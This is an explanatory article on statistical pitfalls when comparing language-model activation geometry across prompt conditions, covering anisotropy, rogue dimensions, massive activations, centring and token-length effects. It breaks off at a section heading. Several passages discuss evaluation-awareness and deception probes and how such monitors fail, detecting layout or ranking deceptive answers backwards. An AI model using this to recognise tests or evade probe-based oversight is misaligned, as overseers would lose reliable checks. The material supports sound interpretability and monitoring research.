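# Statistical pitfalls in comparing activation geometry across prompt conditions

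## What is measured when two kinds of prompt are said to differ in activation geometry?

Activation geometry is the arrangement of the vectors of numbers that a language model computes while it processes text. Researchers describe it with distances, angles and clusters. Studies often compare prompt conditions, which are sets of prompts that share a property. For example, one set might address the model as a named character and the other as a plain assistant. The researcher runs the model on every prompt, combines the resulting vectors into one per prompt, and checks whether vectors from the same condition lie closer together than vectors from different conditions. If they do, researchers usually conclude that the model represents the property in some way.

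Conclusions of this kind now matter in several debates. Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, found a direction in the activations of three open models that tracks how far a model has moved from its default assistant character, and they reduced harmful behaviour by limiting activations along it. Beckmann and Butlin (2026), in *Where is the Mind?*, draw on such persona findings to ask which entity in a language model, if any, would count as a mind and so could have welfare to protect. *Functional Welfare for AI Safety* (2026) argues that welfare-like states, if models have them, affect behaviour and therefore matter for safety too. Evidence that a model distinguishes tests from real use would cast doubt on the tests, and a direction that marks deception could serve as a lie detector that needs little compute. A developer who mistakes an effect of prompt length for any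 of these things may install a monitor that does not work.

### From text to vectors

A language model operates on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It starts with a fixed vector for each token and passes these vectors through a stack of blocks, usually called layers. As Beckmann and Butlin explain, each block has an attention part, which brings in information from earlier positions in the text, and a multi-layer perceptron, which transforms the vector at each position separately.

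Both parts add to the existing vector and leave the old contents in the sum. The running total is the residual stream. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, define it as the original token vector plus the output of all previous layers. In the notation of *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026), where "FFN" is another name for the perceptron and "MHA" stands for attention, layer ℓ performs the update

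$$h_{\ell} = h_{\ell-1} + \Delta_{\ell}^{\mathrm{MHA}} + \Delta_{\ell}^{\mathrm{FFN}}.$$

After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final position into a probability for every possible next token.

A hidden state, or activation, is the value of the residual stream for one token at one layer. In Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model with 32 layers, each hidden state consists of 4,096 numbers. A document of 1,631 tokens therefore produces 52,192 hidden states, or about 214 million numbers. A document of a different length produces a different number of hidden states, and there is no obvious way to pair the two sets. Every study has to reduce this data before it can compare prompts.

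### The usual procedure

*Identity as Attractor* (Vasilenko, 2026) is a short paper that includes nearly every step of the standard design. Vasilenko tested whether an identity document, a long text that specifies an AI agent's character, priorities and memory, puts a model into a characteristic region of activation space. The prompts were one original document, seven paraphrases of it, and seven control documents of similar layout and length for other agents, such as a financial analyst and a fitness coach.

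Vasilenko ran Llama 3.1 8B Instruct once on each document and took the hidden states at layers 8, 16 and 24. Mean pooling then reduced each document to one vector per layer. For a document of T tokens, the pooled vector is

$$\bar h_{\ell} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} h_{\ell,t}.$$

The next step is to measure how far apart two pooled vectors point. Cosine similarity is the cosine of the angle between them, and cosine distance is one minus that:

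$$D(u,v) = 1 - \frac{u \cdot v}{\lVert u\rVert\,\lVert v\rVert}.$$

The cosine distance between two vectors is 0 if they point the same way, whatever their lengths, and 1 if they are at right angles. There are 28 distances between pairs of the eight versions of the identity document, and 56 between those versions and the seven controls. At layer 16, the distances averaged 0.0121 among the versions and 0.0329 between versions and controls, or angles of about 9 and 15 degrees. Both averages are small, partly because hidden states tend to point in similar directions whatever the text, a property called anisotropy. Vasilenko reported a p-value of 1.4 × 10⁻³³ and a Cohen's d of 1.886 for the difference, and included a two-dimensional plot in which the identity documents form a separate cluster.

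Other researchers choose differently at almost every step. Lu and colleagues averaged over the model's response tokens only. They generated 1,200 responses for each of 275 roles and mostly used the middle layer. Schiekiera, Zimmer and colleagues (2026), in *From Associations to Activations*, averaged each word's hidden state over 50 sentences to get one vector per word. *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) computed a direction at each of 80 layers for each of six datasets, 480 in all, and kept the best-performing direction from each dataset.

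Plotting the vectors also involves choices. Vasilenko used t-SNE, which places points on a page so that close neighbours tend to stay close. It does not preserve the distances between clusters, so a wide gap on the page may be a narrow one in the data. Lu and colleagues used principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which the vectors vary most and plots the top few. In their three models, it took between 4 and 19 directions to account for 70% of the variation among roles, so a two-axis plot can leave out a good deal.

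### A worked example

Suppose a model's hidden states had only three numbers each, and a researcher wrote three persona prompts (A1 to A3) and three plain prompts (B1 to B3). Prompt A3 has two tokens, with hidden states (9, 2, 5) and (5, 6, 3) at the chosen layer. Averaging them gives A3's vector, (7, 4, 4). The same procedure gives the other five vectors.

| Persona prompts | Plain prompts |
|---|---|
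| A1 = (8, 4, 1) | B1 = (4, 8, 1) |
| A2 = (8, 1, 4) | B2 = (1, 8, 4) |
| A3 = (7, 4, 4) | B3 = (4, 7, 4) |

Each of these vectors has length 9, since the squares of its entries sum to 81. The cosine similarity of A1 and A2 is (8×8 + 4×1 + 1×4) / 81 = 72/81, so their distance is 1 − 72/81 = 0.111. The distances from A1 to A3 and from A2 to A3 are both 0.062. The plain prompts happen to give the same three values, so the mean within-condition distance is 0.078.

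The nine distances between conditions are larger:

| | B1 | B2 | B3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 0.198 | 0.457 | 0.210 |
| A2 | 0.457 | 0.605 | 0.321 |
| A3 | 0.210 | 0.321 | 0.111 |

Their mean is 0.321, about four times the within-condition figure. The conditions form two clusters. The arithmetic would be the same if the persona prompts were also longer, or if a different person had written them.

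### The statistics that accompany the distances

Cohen's d is the difference between two means divided by a standard deviation, usually pooled from both groups. In the example, the means differ by 0.243 and the pooled standard deviation of the distances is 0.126, so d is about 1.93. By a common convention, a d above 0.8 is "large". Lakens (2013), in *Calculating and reporting effect sizes to facilitate cumulative science*, warns that these cut-offs are arbitrary, and *Improving statistical reporting in psychology* points out that Cohen acknowledged this himself.

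A p-value is the probability of a test statistic at least as large as the observed one if every assumption behind the test were correct, including that there is no effect. Greenland, Senn and colleagues (2016) stress the word "every" in *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power*. A tiny p-value means the data fit the whole set of assumptions poorly, but it does not identify which assumption is wrong. People often miss this. *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals*, a review of 55 studies, found widespread misreadings even among people with advanced statistical training.

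In a permutation test, the researcher shuffles the condition labels many times, recalculates the result after each shuffle, and counts how often it is at least as large as the real one. Six prompts can be split into two groups of three in only ten ways. The true split in the example gives the largest gap of the ten, so the p-value is 1/10, the lowest possible value for groups of this size. An ordinary two-sided t-test on the fifteen distances gives a p-value of about 0.003 because it treats the distances as independent, even though they all come from the same six prompts.

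A probe is a simple classifier trained to predict a label, here the condition, from hidden states. One popular kind subtracts the mean vector of one condition from the mean vector of the other and scores each new vector by its position along that direction. *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* (2025) uses this kind of probe to study test awareness. In the example, the difference of means is (14/3, −14/3, 0), so the score is proportional to the first number minus the second. That difference is 4, 7 and 3 for the persona prompts and −4, −7 and −3 for the plain ones.

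AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, summarises how well such scores separate two conditions. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen prompt from one condition scores higher than a randomly chosen prompt from the other, which Lakens discusses as the "probability of superiority". Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. The toy probe reaches 1 on the six prompts used to build it, but this means little because, with 4,096 numbers per vector and only a few dozen prompts, a linear classifier can almost always separate the prompts under any labelling, even a random one. AUROC is therefore more informative when computed on prompts outside the training set. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) summarises earlier work in which deception probes reached 0.96 to 0.999 on such prompts.

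### Four claims that one result can seem to support

A paper that reports different geometry for two conditions may be claiming that the activations differ, that they differ because of the intended property, that the difference holds for new prompts, or that the model uses the difference when it produces its output. Each of these claims needs its own evidence, but authors often move from one to another within a paragraph.

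Two different prompts are almost certain to produce different activations. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, proved that in standard models of this type two different prompts almost surely produce different hidden states at the last token. Their argument is that the hidden state varies smoothly with the model's parameters, so the parameter settings that give two prompts identical states take up zero volume, and random initialisation and ordinary training have zero probability of landing on one. They also searched for counterexamples among 100,000 prompts, or about five billion pairs, and found none. The closest pair in the final layer of Llama 3.1 8B was 0.620 apart, against a threshold of 0.000001 for calling two states identical.

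The theorem covers only single prompts and last-token states, so it does not imply that groups of prompts will form clusters or that averages over tokens can never coincide. But prompts in the same condition nearly always share more than the property under study, such as words, a typical length or a layout, and any of these can bring the group closer together. *Metric Choice Determines Semantic Geometry in LLM Hidden States* reports that raw distances generally grow from layer to layer for strings of random tokens as well as for sensible text, so distance between prompts does not require meaning. Separation between conditions is therefore expected, and researchers still need to find out what explains it. A lack of separation can also mislead. *When Cosine Similarity Fails to Reflect Linearly Accessible Structure in Dialogue Models* (2026) concerns persona structure that a trained probe recovers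 but plain cosine similarity misses.

Whether the intended property is responsible for a difference in activations depends more on the prompts than on the model. In *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, Devbunova (2026) trained a probe in the usual way to distinguish test questions from ordinary user requests. The probe labelled 98.8% of the benchmark questions as tests, but it also labelled 94.5% of user requests as tests when they were rewritten in the layout of a benchmark question. It labelled none of the conversational test prompts as tests, which suggests it was detecting layout. When Devbunova trained a second probe on data that balanced layout across the two labels, false positives on the rewritten requests fell to 7.2%, so the activations did carry some information beyond layout. It is less certain what that information was, because the conversational test prompts were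 opening lines from a single dialogue dataset, and a probe could succeed by detecting the dataset.

*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) builds its direction from 16 pairs of prompts. The prompts in each pair have the same task, style and length, and differ only in wording that suggests a test or real use. This matching rules out length and topic as explanations, but not the wording itself. The result could be the same whether the model just registers the word "benchmark" or infers that it is being tested.

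Whether a probe works on new prompts is a separate question, and the answer depends on how much those prompts differ from the training prompts. *Rift* (2026) describes a deception probe that, after training on one family of models, detects deception in two others and across different ways of eliciting the lie. That is a far harder test than a random split of one dataset. *The Truth Was Never Gone* shows how a probe can fail such a test. When a model answers honestly, the true answer and the model's answer are the same, so training only on honest answers cannot determine which of the two a probe tracks. Good performance on held-out honest examples would not reveal the problem. *The Truth Was Never Gone* reports that on deceptive answers, such probes had an AUROC near zero at the final layer, meaning that they ranked true and false almost perfectly backwards. Probes trained on both honest and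 deceptive contexts scored 1.000.

Even a stable, correctly identified difference need not affect what the model does. Robbani (2026), in *Readable, Faithful, Used*, compared how a model internally arranges 169 demographic groups with how far apart those groups' answers are in real opinion surveys. In some attention heads (components of a layer's attention), the two arrangements agreed well, with a rank correlation of up to 0.63. Yet replacing the whole demographic identity in the prompt moved the model's predicted survey answers by less than 2% of their error.

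To show that a model uses a difference in its activations, a researcher has to change the activations and observe the output. In *Language Models Act on Hidden Valence*, Berg and Kaiser (2026) began with the standard method of averaging hidden states over the tokens of passages about good and bad feelings and subtracting one mean from the other. They then removed directions that also varied strongly in neutral text. Next, they had a model write short descriptions of two meaningless "zones" and processed the same text again, adding the resulting vector only at the tokens about one zone. They then switched the vector off and asked the model to pick a zone. The text was identical in all conditions, but the choice shifted in proportion to the strength of the vector, robustly in five of the seven models. This is much stronger evidence than a cluster plot that the direction can influence behaviour,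 but it does not show that ordinary prompts move a model's activations along it by a comparable amount. Berg and Kaiser leave open whether any experience accompanies it, and *Beyond Behavioural Trade-Offs* (2026), a study of how a model makes choices involving pain and pleasure, also separates evidence about internal representation from claims about feeling.

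## Why can unrelated prompts have very similar activations?

Two prompts on unrelated subjects can produce hidden states that point in nearly the same direction. In Vasilenko's study, the identity documents and the control documents for other agents had an average cosine similarity of about 0.97 at layer 16. Their similar layout may partly explain this, and anisotropy probably contributes too. Whether 0.97 is high depends on the typical similarity between two random documents at the same layer of the same model.

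### How a shared component compresses cosine similarity

Suppose that every hidden state is the sum of a shared vector of length 10, which is the same for all prompts, and a private vector of length 3 at right angles to it. If c is the cosine between the private parts of two prompts, the cosine between the full vectors is

$$\cos(u,v) = \frac{100 + 9c}{109}.$$

Two prompts whose private parts have nothing in common (c = 0) still have a cosine of 100/109, or about 0.92. As the similarity of the private parts rises from 0 to 1, the cosine rises only from 0.92 to 1, so a cosine of 0.96 corresponds to a private similarity of only about 0.5.

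This compression shrinks every cosine distance by the same factor of about 12, so it does not by itself create a difference between conditions. The ratio of between-condition to within-condition distance stays the same, and so does Cohen's d. A difference can appear, however, when the private parts are longer in one condition than in the other. Suppose the private vectors have length 3 in condition A and length 6 in condition B, and are all at right angles to one another. The cosine distance is then 0.08 between two A prompts, 0.18 between an A prompt and a B prompt, and 0.26 between two B prompts. Condition A looks like a tight cluster, although its prompts share nothing with one another that they do not also share with the B prompts. This can easily happen in real studies, since averaging over more tokens tends to shorten the private part.

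### The random-pair baseline

The usual measure of anisotropy is the average cosine similarity between the hidden states of words sampled at random from different contexts. It comes from *How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?* (Ethayarajh, 2019). If the vectors pointed evenly in all directions, the average would be 0. In GPT-2, it was roughly 0.6 in layers 2 to 8 and rose to almost 1 in the last layer. BERT and ELMo were also anisotropic in every layer above the input.

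Ethayarajh wanted to know how much a word's vector changes with its context, and anisotropy could reverse the answer. If occurrences of the same word have an average cosine of 0.95, the word seems to change little. But if random pairs of words average 0.99, occurrences of that one word are less alike than random words are. Ethayarajh therefore computed a separate baseline for each layer and subtracted it:

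$$\text{adjusted similarity} = \text{measured similarity} - \text{mean cosine of random pairs}.$$

For prompts, the equivalent baseline is the average cosine between unrelated prompts, computed in the same way as the cosines under study. Subtracting this baseline moves the zero point but does not undo the compression. In the example above, subtracting the baseline of 0.917 from a cosine of 0.96 leaves 0.043, and dividing that by 1 − 0.917 recovers the private similarity of about 0.5. Without the division, the adjusted similarity may fall from one layer to the next because the baseline rises, even if what the prompts share stays the same.

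Baseline cosine similarity differs widely between models. *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations* (2026) compared the last hidden states of different prompts and found an average cosine of around 0.2 for a Llama and a Mistral model, but around 0.8 for a Pythia model, with little change across layers. Earlier researchers found that cosine rose across Llama's layers, but they compared tokens within a single prompt, which share a context. Baselines therefore transfer poorly between models and between kinds of vector.

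### Rogue dimensions

A narrow cone of vectors could come from a slight bias in every coordinate or a large one in a few. Timkey and van Schijndel (2021), in *All Bark and No Bite*, settled this for four models by splitting cosine similarity into one term per coordinate:

$$\cos(u,v) = \sum_{i=1}^{d} \frac{u_i v_i}{\lVert u\rVert\,\lVert v\rVert}.$$

Timkey and van Schijndel averaged each coordinate's contribution to cosine similarity over 500,000 random pairs of tokens from Wikipedia. The models had 768 coordinates each, so if all coordinates contributed equally, each would supply about 0.13% of the total. In two layers of XLNet, a single coordinate supplied more than 99%. In the last layer of GPT-2, three coordinates supplied about 97%. They called these coordinates rogue dimensions. The one in XLNet's last layer had an average value of 180, while the other coordinates averaged −0.08 with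 a standard deviation of 0.77.

Much smaller values are enough to distort a comparison. Take hidden states with 4,096 coordinates, one of which is always 50, while the other 4,095 vary independently around zero with a variance of 1. The cosine between two unrelated prompts is then about

$$\frac{50^2}{50^2 + 4095} = \frac{2500}{6595} \approx 0.38.$$

Without that coordinate, the cosine would be close to 0, usually within about 0.02 of it.

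A large, constant coordinate raises every cosine, but the other coordinates still determine which pairs are more alike, unlike when the large coordinate varies. To distinguish these cases, Timkey and van Schijndel deleted the coordinates that contributed most to the cosines and measured how much of the variance in the original cosines the new ones explained. In layer 11 of BERT, the new cosines explained only 5% after one deletion. In GPT-2's last layer, they explained 82% after one deletion and 23% after three. For older methods that give each word one fixed vector, they explained more than 90% even after five. Euclidean (straight-line) distance had the same weakness as cosine.

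The rogue dimensions mostly tracked position and punctuation. In layers 2 to 11 of GPT-2 and RoBERTa, a relative of BERT, pairs of tokens at the start of a text had an average cosine similarity above 0.99, compared with 0.62 in GPT-2 and 0.56 in RoBERTa for tokens elsewhere. Full stops also had distinctive values in these dimensions. Two prompt conditions that differ in punctuation could therefore separate because of one coordinate. That coordinate may have little effect on the output, since setting the dominant coordinates to zero in the last layer barely changed the predictions of GPT-2 and XLNet.

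### Very large activations at the first token

In newer models, the most extreme values occur at a few tokens, especially the first. Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024) found in *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* that one coordinate of Llama 2 7B averages about 2,557 at the first token in the middle layers, while the median activation is about 0.2. Some models have these massive activations only at the first token. Others also have them at full stops, line breaks or words such as "and" and "of", so a difference in layout can change how many tokens in a prompt have them.

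The terms in this literature overlap. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) credits Timkey and van Schijndel with first identifying massive activations, in GPT-2. But a massive activation is one number at one token, while a coordinate can also be large at many tokens. Sun, Chen and colleagues found 10 coordinates of this second kind in one Llama 2 model and 25 in another, and none of them held massive activations. The distinction matters because leaving out the first token removes its massive activation but does not remove a coordinate that is large throughout the text.

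Massive activations carry almost no information about the prompt, yet the model depends on them. When Sun, Chen and colleagues set four of them to zero in Llama 2 7B, at the layer where they first appear, average accuracy on five benchmarks fell from 69% to 37%. Replacing them with their average values had almost no effect. By contrast, removing GPT-2's rogue dimensions had little effect, perhaps because Timkey and van Schijndel intervened near the end of the network.

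*The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (Sun, Canziani and colleagues, 2026) explains why a token's position matters more than its content. The first token can attend only to itself, so attention applies the same fixed linear transformation to it in every prompt, which pushes its vector towards a particular trigger direction. A perceptron in an early layer then strongly amplifies anything along that direction. In Llama 3 8B, 99.8% of vocabulary items produced massive activations when placed first. After the amplification, the affected tokens have cosine similarities close to 1 with one another, whatever the tokens are. The residual stream carries the large values through the middle layers, and a late layer cancels them by adding values of the opposite sign. The middle layers, which researchers often choose for comparing prompts, are therefore the most affected.

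Researchers dispute part of this explanation. Sun, Canziani and colleagues assume that one step inside the perceptron leaves its input nearly unchanged for these tokens. Mao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models*, found that this assumption approximately holds in only one of the six models they examined. They trace the effect to a single coordinate of the perceptron's input. In Llama 3.2 1B, that coordinate was 8.8 at the first token of one random string, while every other coordinate was below 2 in magnitude. The resulting activations can reach about 400. Both accounts have the same consequence for a study of prompt geometry.

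If every prompt begins with the same token, the activations at that position are identical, because the hidden states of a fixed first token do not depend on the text after it (*Massive Activations in Hybrid Linear Attention Large Language Models*, 2026). Many models insert a special beginning-of-sequence token, but *What Makes Position Zero Special?* (2026) reports that open models do not do this consistently, so in some of them the first word of the prompt takes that position. Averaging across tokens does not remove the problem. In a 50-token prompt, a value of 2,557 at the first token adds about 51 to the average for that coordinate, roughly the size of the shared coordinate in the example above.

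Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs*, proved that one very long vector is enough to make a prompt's hidden states anisotropic. They define anisotropy differently from Ethayarajh, as the share of the tokens' total squared length that lies along the most dominant direction. If the first token's squared length is r times the combined squared length of all the others, this share is at least r/(r + 1). With a first token of length 100 and 1,000 other tokens of length 1, r is 10 and the share is at least 0.91. Ethayarajh's average over random pairs would hardly change, because few random pairs include the first token. Two papers can therefore correctly report very different anisotropy for the same model if they use different definitions.

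An ablation by Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues supports the proof. When they removed the first perceptron's contribution to the first token in Llama 3 8B, that token's length stayed at no more than twice that of the other tokens, and the hidden states no longer collapsed onto one direction. Gemma 7B reaches the same imbalance differently, because all its tokens start out long and the model then shortens every one except the first.

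Newer designs do not reliably avoid massive activations, so a researcher has to check each model separately. *Massive Activations Are Architecturally Robust* (2026) describes small models with a separate, protected channel for the answer. The same first-token outlier reappeared inside that channel. Sun, Canziani and colleagues had more success when they added a step to normalise each block's output, which rescales its vectors to a standard size. In a model with 7 billion parameters, this cut the largest activation from 3,818 to 520 without making the model's predictions worse.

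### What each remedy assumes

Four corrections are common, and each depends on an assumption about which part of the activations is irrelevant.

| Remedy | Assumption | When it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Subtract a mean vector | The shared component is the same for every prompt | A rogue dimension varies widely between prompts |
| Standardise each coordinate (subtract its mean, divide by its standard deviation) | Every coordinate deserves equal weight | Coordinates that barely vary contain mostly noise |
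| Remove the top principal components | The directions of greatest variation are irrelevant | The property under study lies along one of them |
| Compare the rank order of the coordinates | The order matters and the sizes do not | The sizes carry information |

Timkey and van Schijndel tested all four against human ratings of word similarity. Standardising worked best, with consistent gains everywhere except the early layers of BERT. Subtracting the mean helped in most models but not in the last layers of GPT-2 and XLNet, where the rogue dimensions vary too much. Removing the top seven components failed in the last layers of GPT-2 and RoBERTa, and the result depended heavily on how many components they removed. Using ranks helped in every layer of every model, though often less than standardising.

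Ranks work because they limit the influence of any one coordinate. In the example with 4,096 coordinates, the constant value of 50 would hold the top rank in every vector. It would add about 0.0007 to the rank correlation between two prompts, compared with 0.38 to their cosine. Ranks also need no outside data, whereas the other three remedies need a sample of text to estimate means, standard deviations or components.

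Removing components can erase the difference between the conditions being compared. When two conditions differ strongly, the top component, which is the direction of greatest variation in the pooled data, may be the difference between them. In the earlier worked example with six three-number prompts, the top component lies exactly along the line between the two condition means, so removing it makes those means identical.

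### Why the reference mean must come from other text

Centring, or subtracting a mean, seems the most harmless of the four. But if the researcher computes the mean from the prompts under comparison, the result is fixed in advance. Let a and b be the mean vectors of two conditions with equal numbers of prompts. The grand mean is (a + b)/2, and subtracting it gives

$$a - \frac{a+b}{2} = \frac{a-b}{2}, \qquad b - \frac{a+b}{2} = -\frac{a-b}{2}.$$

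The two centred means are exact opposites, with a cosine of −1, unless the original means were identical. If the conditions have unequal numbers of prompts, the centred means differ in length but still point in opposite directions. This opposition follows algebraically from the centring, so it is not evidence that the model represents the two conditions in opposite directions.

The six-prompt example shows how little the cosine between centred means depends on the data. The condition means are (7.67, 3, 3) for the persona prompts and (3, 7.67, 3) for the plain ones, with a cosine of 0.72. Subtracting the grand mean, (5.33, 5.33, 3), gives (2.33, −2.33, 0) and (−2.33, 2.33, 0), with a cosine of −1. If the prompts are regrouped arbitrarily, with A1, A2 and B1 in one group and the rest in the other, the centred means are (1.33, −1, −1) and (−1.33, 1, 1), and the cosine is again −1.

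Many brain-imaging researchers also subtract the average response to all conditions before correlating the responses to individual conditions, as Garrido, Vaziri-Pashkam and colleagues (2013) describe in *The consequences of subtracting the mean pattern in fMRI multivariate correlation analyses*.

Centring causes fewer problems for comparisons between individual prompts. The grand mean is the same whether the condition labels are true or shuffled, so subtracting it does not invalidate a permutation test on the pairwise distances. Centring does still change the cosines. Among n centred vectors of equal length, the average pairwise cosine must be −1/(n − 1), or −0.2 for six prompts, so a negative cosine need not mean that two prompts are opposed.

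The solution is to estimate the mean from other text, but the choice of text matters too, because an angle depends on the point from which it is measured. In the example, the cosine between the condition means would be 0 with a reference mean of (3, 3, 3) and −0.51 with (4, 4, 3). If the reference text consists of encyclopedia articles and all the prompts are chat messages, whatever chat messages have in common will remain as a shared component. Reference text that resembles the prompts in length and layout, but lacks the property being studied, avoids most of this. Subtracting the same vector from every prompt's activations does not change the Euclidean distances between them, so Euclidean distance is a useful check on any result that appears only after centring.

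### When rank-based measures do better than cosine

*Anisotropy Decides Cosine vs. Rank Metrics for Text Embeddings* (Parupudi, 2026) measured how much these choices matter by comparing 19 similarity measures on 19 models and seven datasets of sentence pairs that people had labelled, for example by how similar in meaning they were. In ten of the models, the most variable coordinate held less than 1% of the total variance, and the best alternative beat cosine by only 0.001 in rank correlation with the human labels. In the other nine, where the share was higher, the best alternative beat cosine's 0.324 by 0.055 on average. The best alternatives compared ranks or added up absolute differences, so no single large coordinate could dominate. Euclidean distance did slightly worse than cosine in both groups.

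GPT-2 was the most extreme case, with one coordinate accounting for 41% of its variance and an average cosine of 0.996 between two random sentences. Across all 19 models, those with a larger share of variance in the top coordinate tended to gain more from replacing cosine with another measure (rank correlation 0.86). Model size did not explain the pattern. Of two models with about seven billion parameters, one gained 0.067 and the other only 0.004.

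To test whether the dominant directions were responsible, Parupudi removed the top ten from each model. In the nine affected models, cosine's score rose from 0.324 to 0.417, and the other measures' advantage over cosine shrank by 87%. Removing ten random directions shrank that advantage by only 10%. In the ten well-spread models, removing the top directions lowered cosine's score by 0.014, evidently because those directions held useful information.

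The well-spread group consists mostly of models trained specifically to compare texts. Studies of prompt conditions use ordinary language models, which mostly fall in the other group, so cosine is least dependable for the models these studies use. But Parupudi's datasets contain short sentences, and agreement with human labels is only one way to judge a similarity measure. The results do not show that ranks would be better at detecting a persona or an awareness of being tested.

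### Conclusions that change with the measure

*In Defense of Cosine Similarity* (2026) argues that every distance measure is a hypothesis about the space. Using cosine similarity assumes that only direction matters. Euclidean distance also counts length and gives all axes equal weight. Mahalanobis distance divides the difference along each direction by how much the data vary in that direction, so differences along highly variable directions count for less.

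The same hidden states can support opposite conclusions depending on whether their top components are removed. For *Meaning Contracts*, Godoy Ortiz (2026) wrote 1,200 sentences in five languages about 40 properties, such as "hot", and compared them in four models with roughly three to five billion parameters. Under plain cosine, the sentences grouped mainly by language. Sentences about the same property were closest together, followed by sentences on the same topic and then unrelated ones, only after at least four top components were removed. With averaged hidden states and the number of removed components used for the main figures, this order held in 19% to 76% of layers, depending on the model.

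Mahalanobis distance, with no components removed, produced a different order in 84% to 100% of layers. Exact translations were still the closest pairs, but freely worded sentences about the same property were farther apart than sentences on unrelated topics. A researcher could therefore conclude from the same activations that a model does or does not group sentences by meaning, depending on the distance measure. Godoy Ortiz regards the two orders as complementary views of one structure, because different wordings of an idea vary along directions in which text in general varies little.

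That interpretation is plausible, but it depends partly on how the researcher estimates the variation. When Godoy Ortiz estimated it from separate sentences on other properties or topics, exact translations remained closest in all 92 configurations, but the full order held in only 41. Other evidence suggests that the corrected cosine captures something real. Halfway through Llama 3.2 3B, a sentence's nearest neighbour in another language expressed the same property 22.5% of the time before top components were removed and 60.8% of the time afterward, compared with 2.5% by chance.

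Trends across layers also depend on the choice of metric. *Metric Choice Determines Semantic Geometry in LLM Hidden States* attributes the growth of Euclidean distance with depth mainly to hidden-state vectors getting longer. Differences in meaning and topic appeared when the hidden states were centred and then compared by cosine. Rising Euclidean distance between two conditions therefore does not show that the model distinguishes them more sharply in later layers. *Emergent Causal-Geometric Dynamics Across Depth in Large Language Models* (2026) compares distances between tokens' hidden states with differences in the model's next-token predictions. In late layers, the angle between hidden states was a better guide to similar predictions than Euclidean distance, which was nearly uninformative.

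Repeating an analysis with a second measure takes little work and helps show whether the result depends on the first. *Latent Structure of Affective Representations in Large Language Models* (2026) maps how a model arranges emotions, measuring the distance between each pair by how accurately a classifier separates them. Cosine distance also produced clear clusters, and the arrangement still matched established human ratings of the emotions across all layers. This makes it unlikely that the arrangement is a product of the classifier. However, both analyses used hidden states averaged over tokens, so the averaging could have distorted both.

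## What does averaging over tokens do to the comparison?

Mean pooling turns a prompt of any length into a single vector, so a 30-token prompt and a 1,000-token prompt become points in the same space. But the longer prompt's average is less noisy, and the researcher has to choose which tokens to include. Either the length or the choice of tokens can create or hide a difference between prompt conditions.

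### Why longer prompts look more alike

Mitra and Kumar (2026), in *Mean-Pooled Cosine Similarity is Not Length-Invariant*, derived how cosine similarity depends on length. Their model of a prompt is deliberately simple. Each token's hidden state is a shared vector μ, the same for every prompt, plus random noise that is independent from token to token:

$$h_i = \mu + \varepsilon_i.$$

Averaging n tokens leaves μ unchanged, but much of the noise cancels. If the noise at one token has an expected squared length of E, the noise in the average has an expected squared length of E/n. In a space with thousands of dimensions, this noise is also nearly at right angles to μ and to the noise in any other prompt. The averages of an m-token prompt and an n-token prompt therefore have squared lengths of about ‖μ‖² + E/m and ‖μ‖² + E/n, and a dot product of about ‖μ‖². Dividing the dot product by the two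 lengths, and writing r for E/‖μ‖², gives

$$\mathbb{E}[\cos] \approx \frac{1}{\sqrt{(1 + r/m)(1 + r/n)}}.$$

The quantity r is the ratio of noise energy to shared energy. Mitra and Kumar checked the formula on random vectors with 4,096 coordinates, using a shared vector of length 10 and noise with a variance of 1 in each coordinate. Here r is 4,096/100, or about 41. The expected cosine is then 0.71 between two 100-token prompts and 0.42 between two 30-token prompts, although their content does not differ.

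Suppose that a study's persona prompts have 100 tokens each and its plain prompts have 30. The expected cosine distance is 0.29 between two persona prompts, 0.45 between a persona prompt and a plain one, and 0.58 between two plain prompts. The first two figures alone suggest the same kind of false cluster as in the previous section. The third reveals the problem, because the plain prompts are farther from one another than from the persona prompts. Vasilenko's comparison left out this third kind of distance, although its documents were of similar length.

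The formula also provides a check that needs no new data. If two conditions differ only in length, the cosine between them should be the geometric mean of the two within-condition cosines. Here that is √(0.71 × 0.42), or 0.55, which matches the cosine distance of 0.45 (1 − 0.55). If the conditions also differed in average direction, the between-condition cosine would be lower than 0.55.

Prompt length can still cause such a shift in direction. In Llama 2 7B, the massive activation at the first token adds about 85 to one coordinate's average in a 30-token prompt but only about 26 in a 100-token prompt. A probe could use this coordinate to tell long prompts from short ones unless the researcher leaves the first token out of the average.

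### How the effect depends on anisotropy

A weak shared vector makes r large, so strongly anisotropic models have a small r. Mitra and Kumar nevertheless treat r as a measure of anisotropy and conclude that the length effect grows in proportion to it. Under the formula, two single tokens have a cosine of 1/(1 + r), which is only 0.02 at r = 41. Mitra and Kumar note that this cosine often exceeds 0.5 in real models, which implies an r below 1. Their simulated vectors are therefore barely anisotropic by the usual measure.

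For two prompts of equal length n, the expected cosine is n/(n + r), and each additional token raises it by about

$$\frac{r}{(n + r)^2}.$$

This sensitivity is greatest when r equals n and decreases as r moves above or below n. The table shows the effect of lengthening both prompts from 30 to 100 tokens.

| r | Cosine of two single tokens | Cosine of two 30-token prompts | Cosine of two 100-token prompts | Increase |
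|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.91 | 0.997 | 0.999 | 0.002 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.968 | 0.990 | 0.022 |
| 10 | 0.09 | 0.750 | 0.909 | 0.159 |
| 41 | 0.02 | 0.42 | 0.71 | 0.29 |
| 1,000 | 0.001 | 0.03 | 0.09 | 0.06 |

The small increases in the first two rows are still a concern, because every distance in a strongly anisotropic model is small. At r = 1, the distance between two 30-token prompts is 0.032, more than three times the 0.010 between two 100-token prompts. At r = 41, the shorter pair is only twice as far apart as the longer pair. A gap of 0.02 can still produce a very large Cohen's d if the distances vary little.

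### Tests on code, translations and captions

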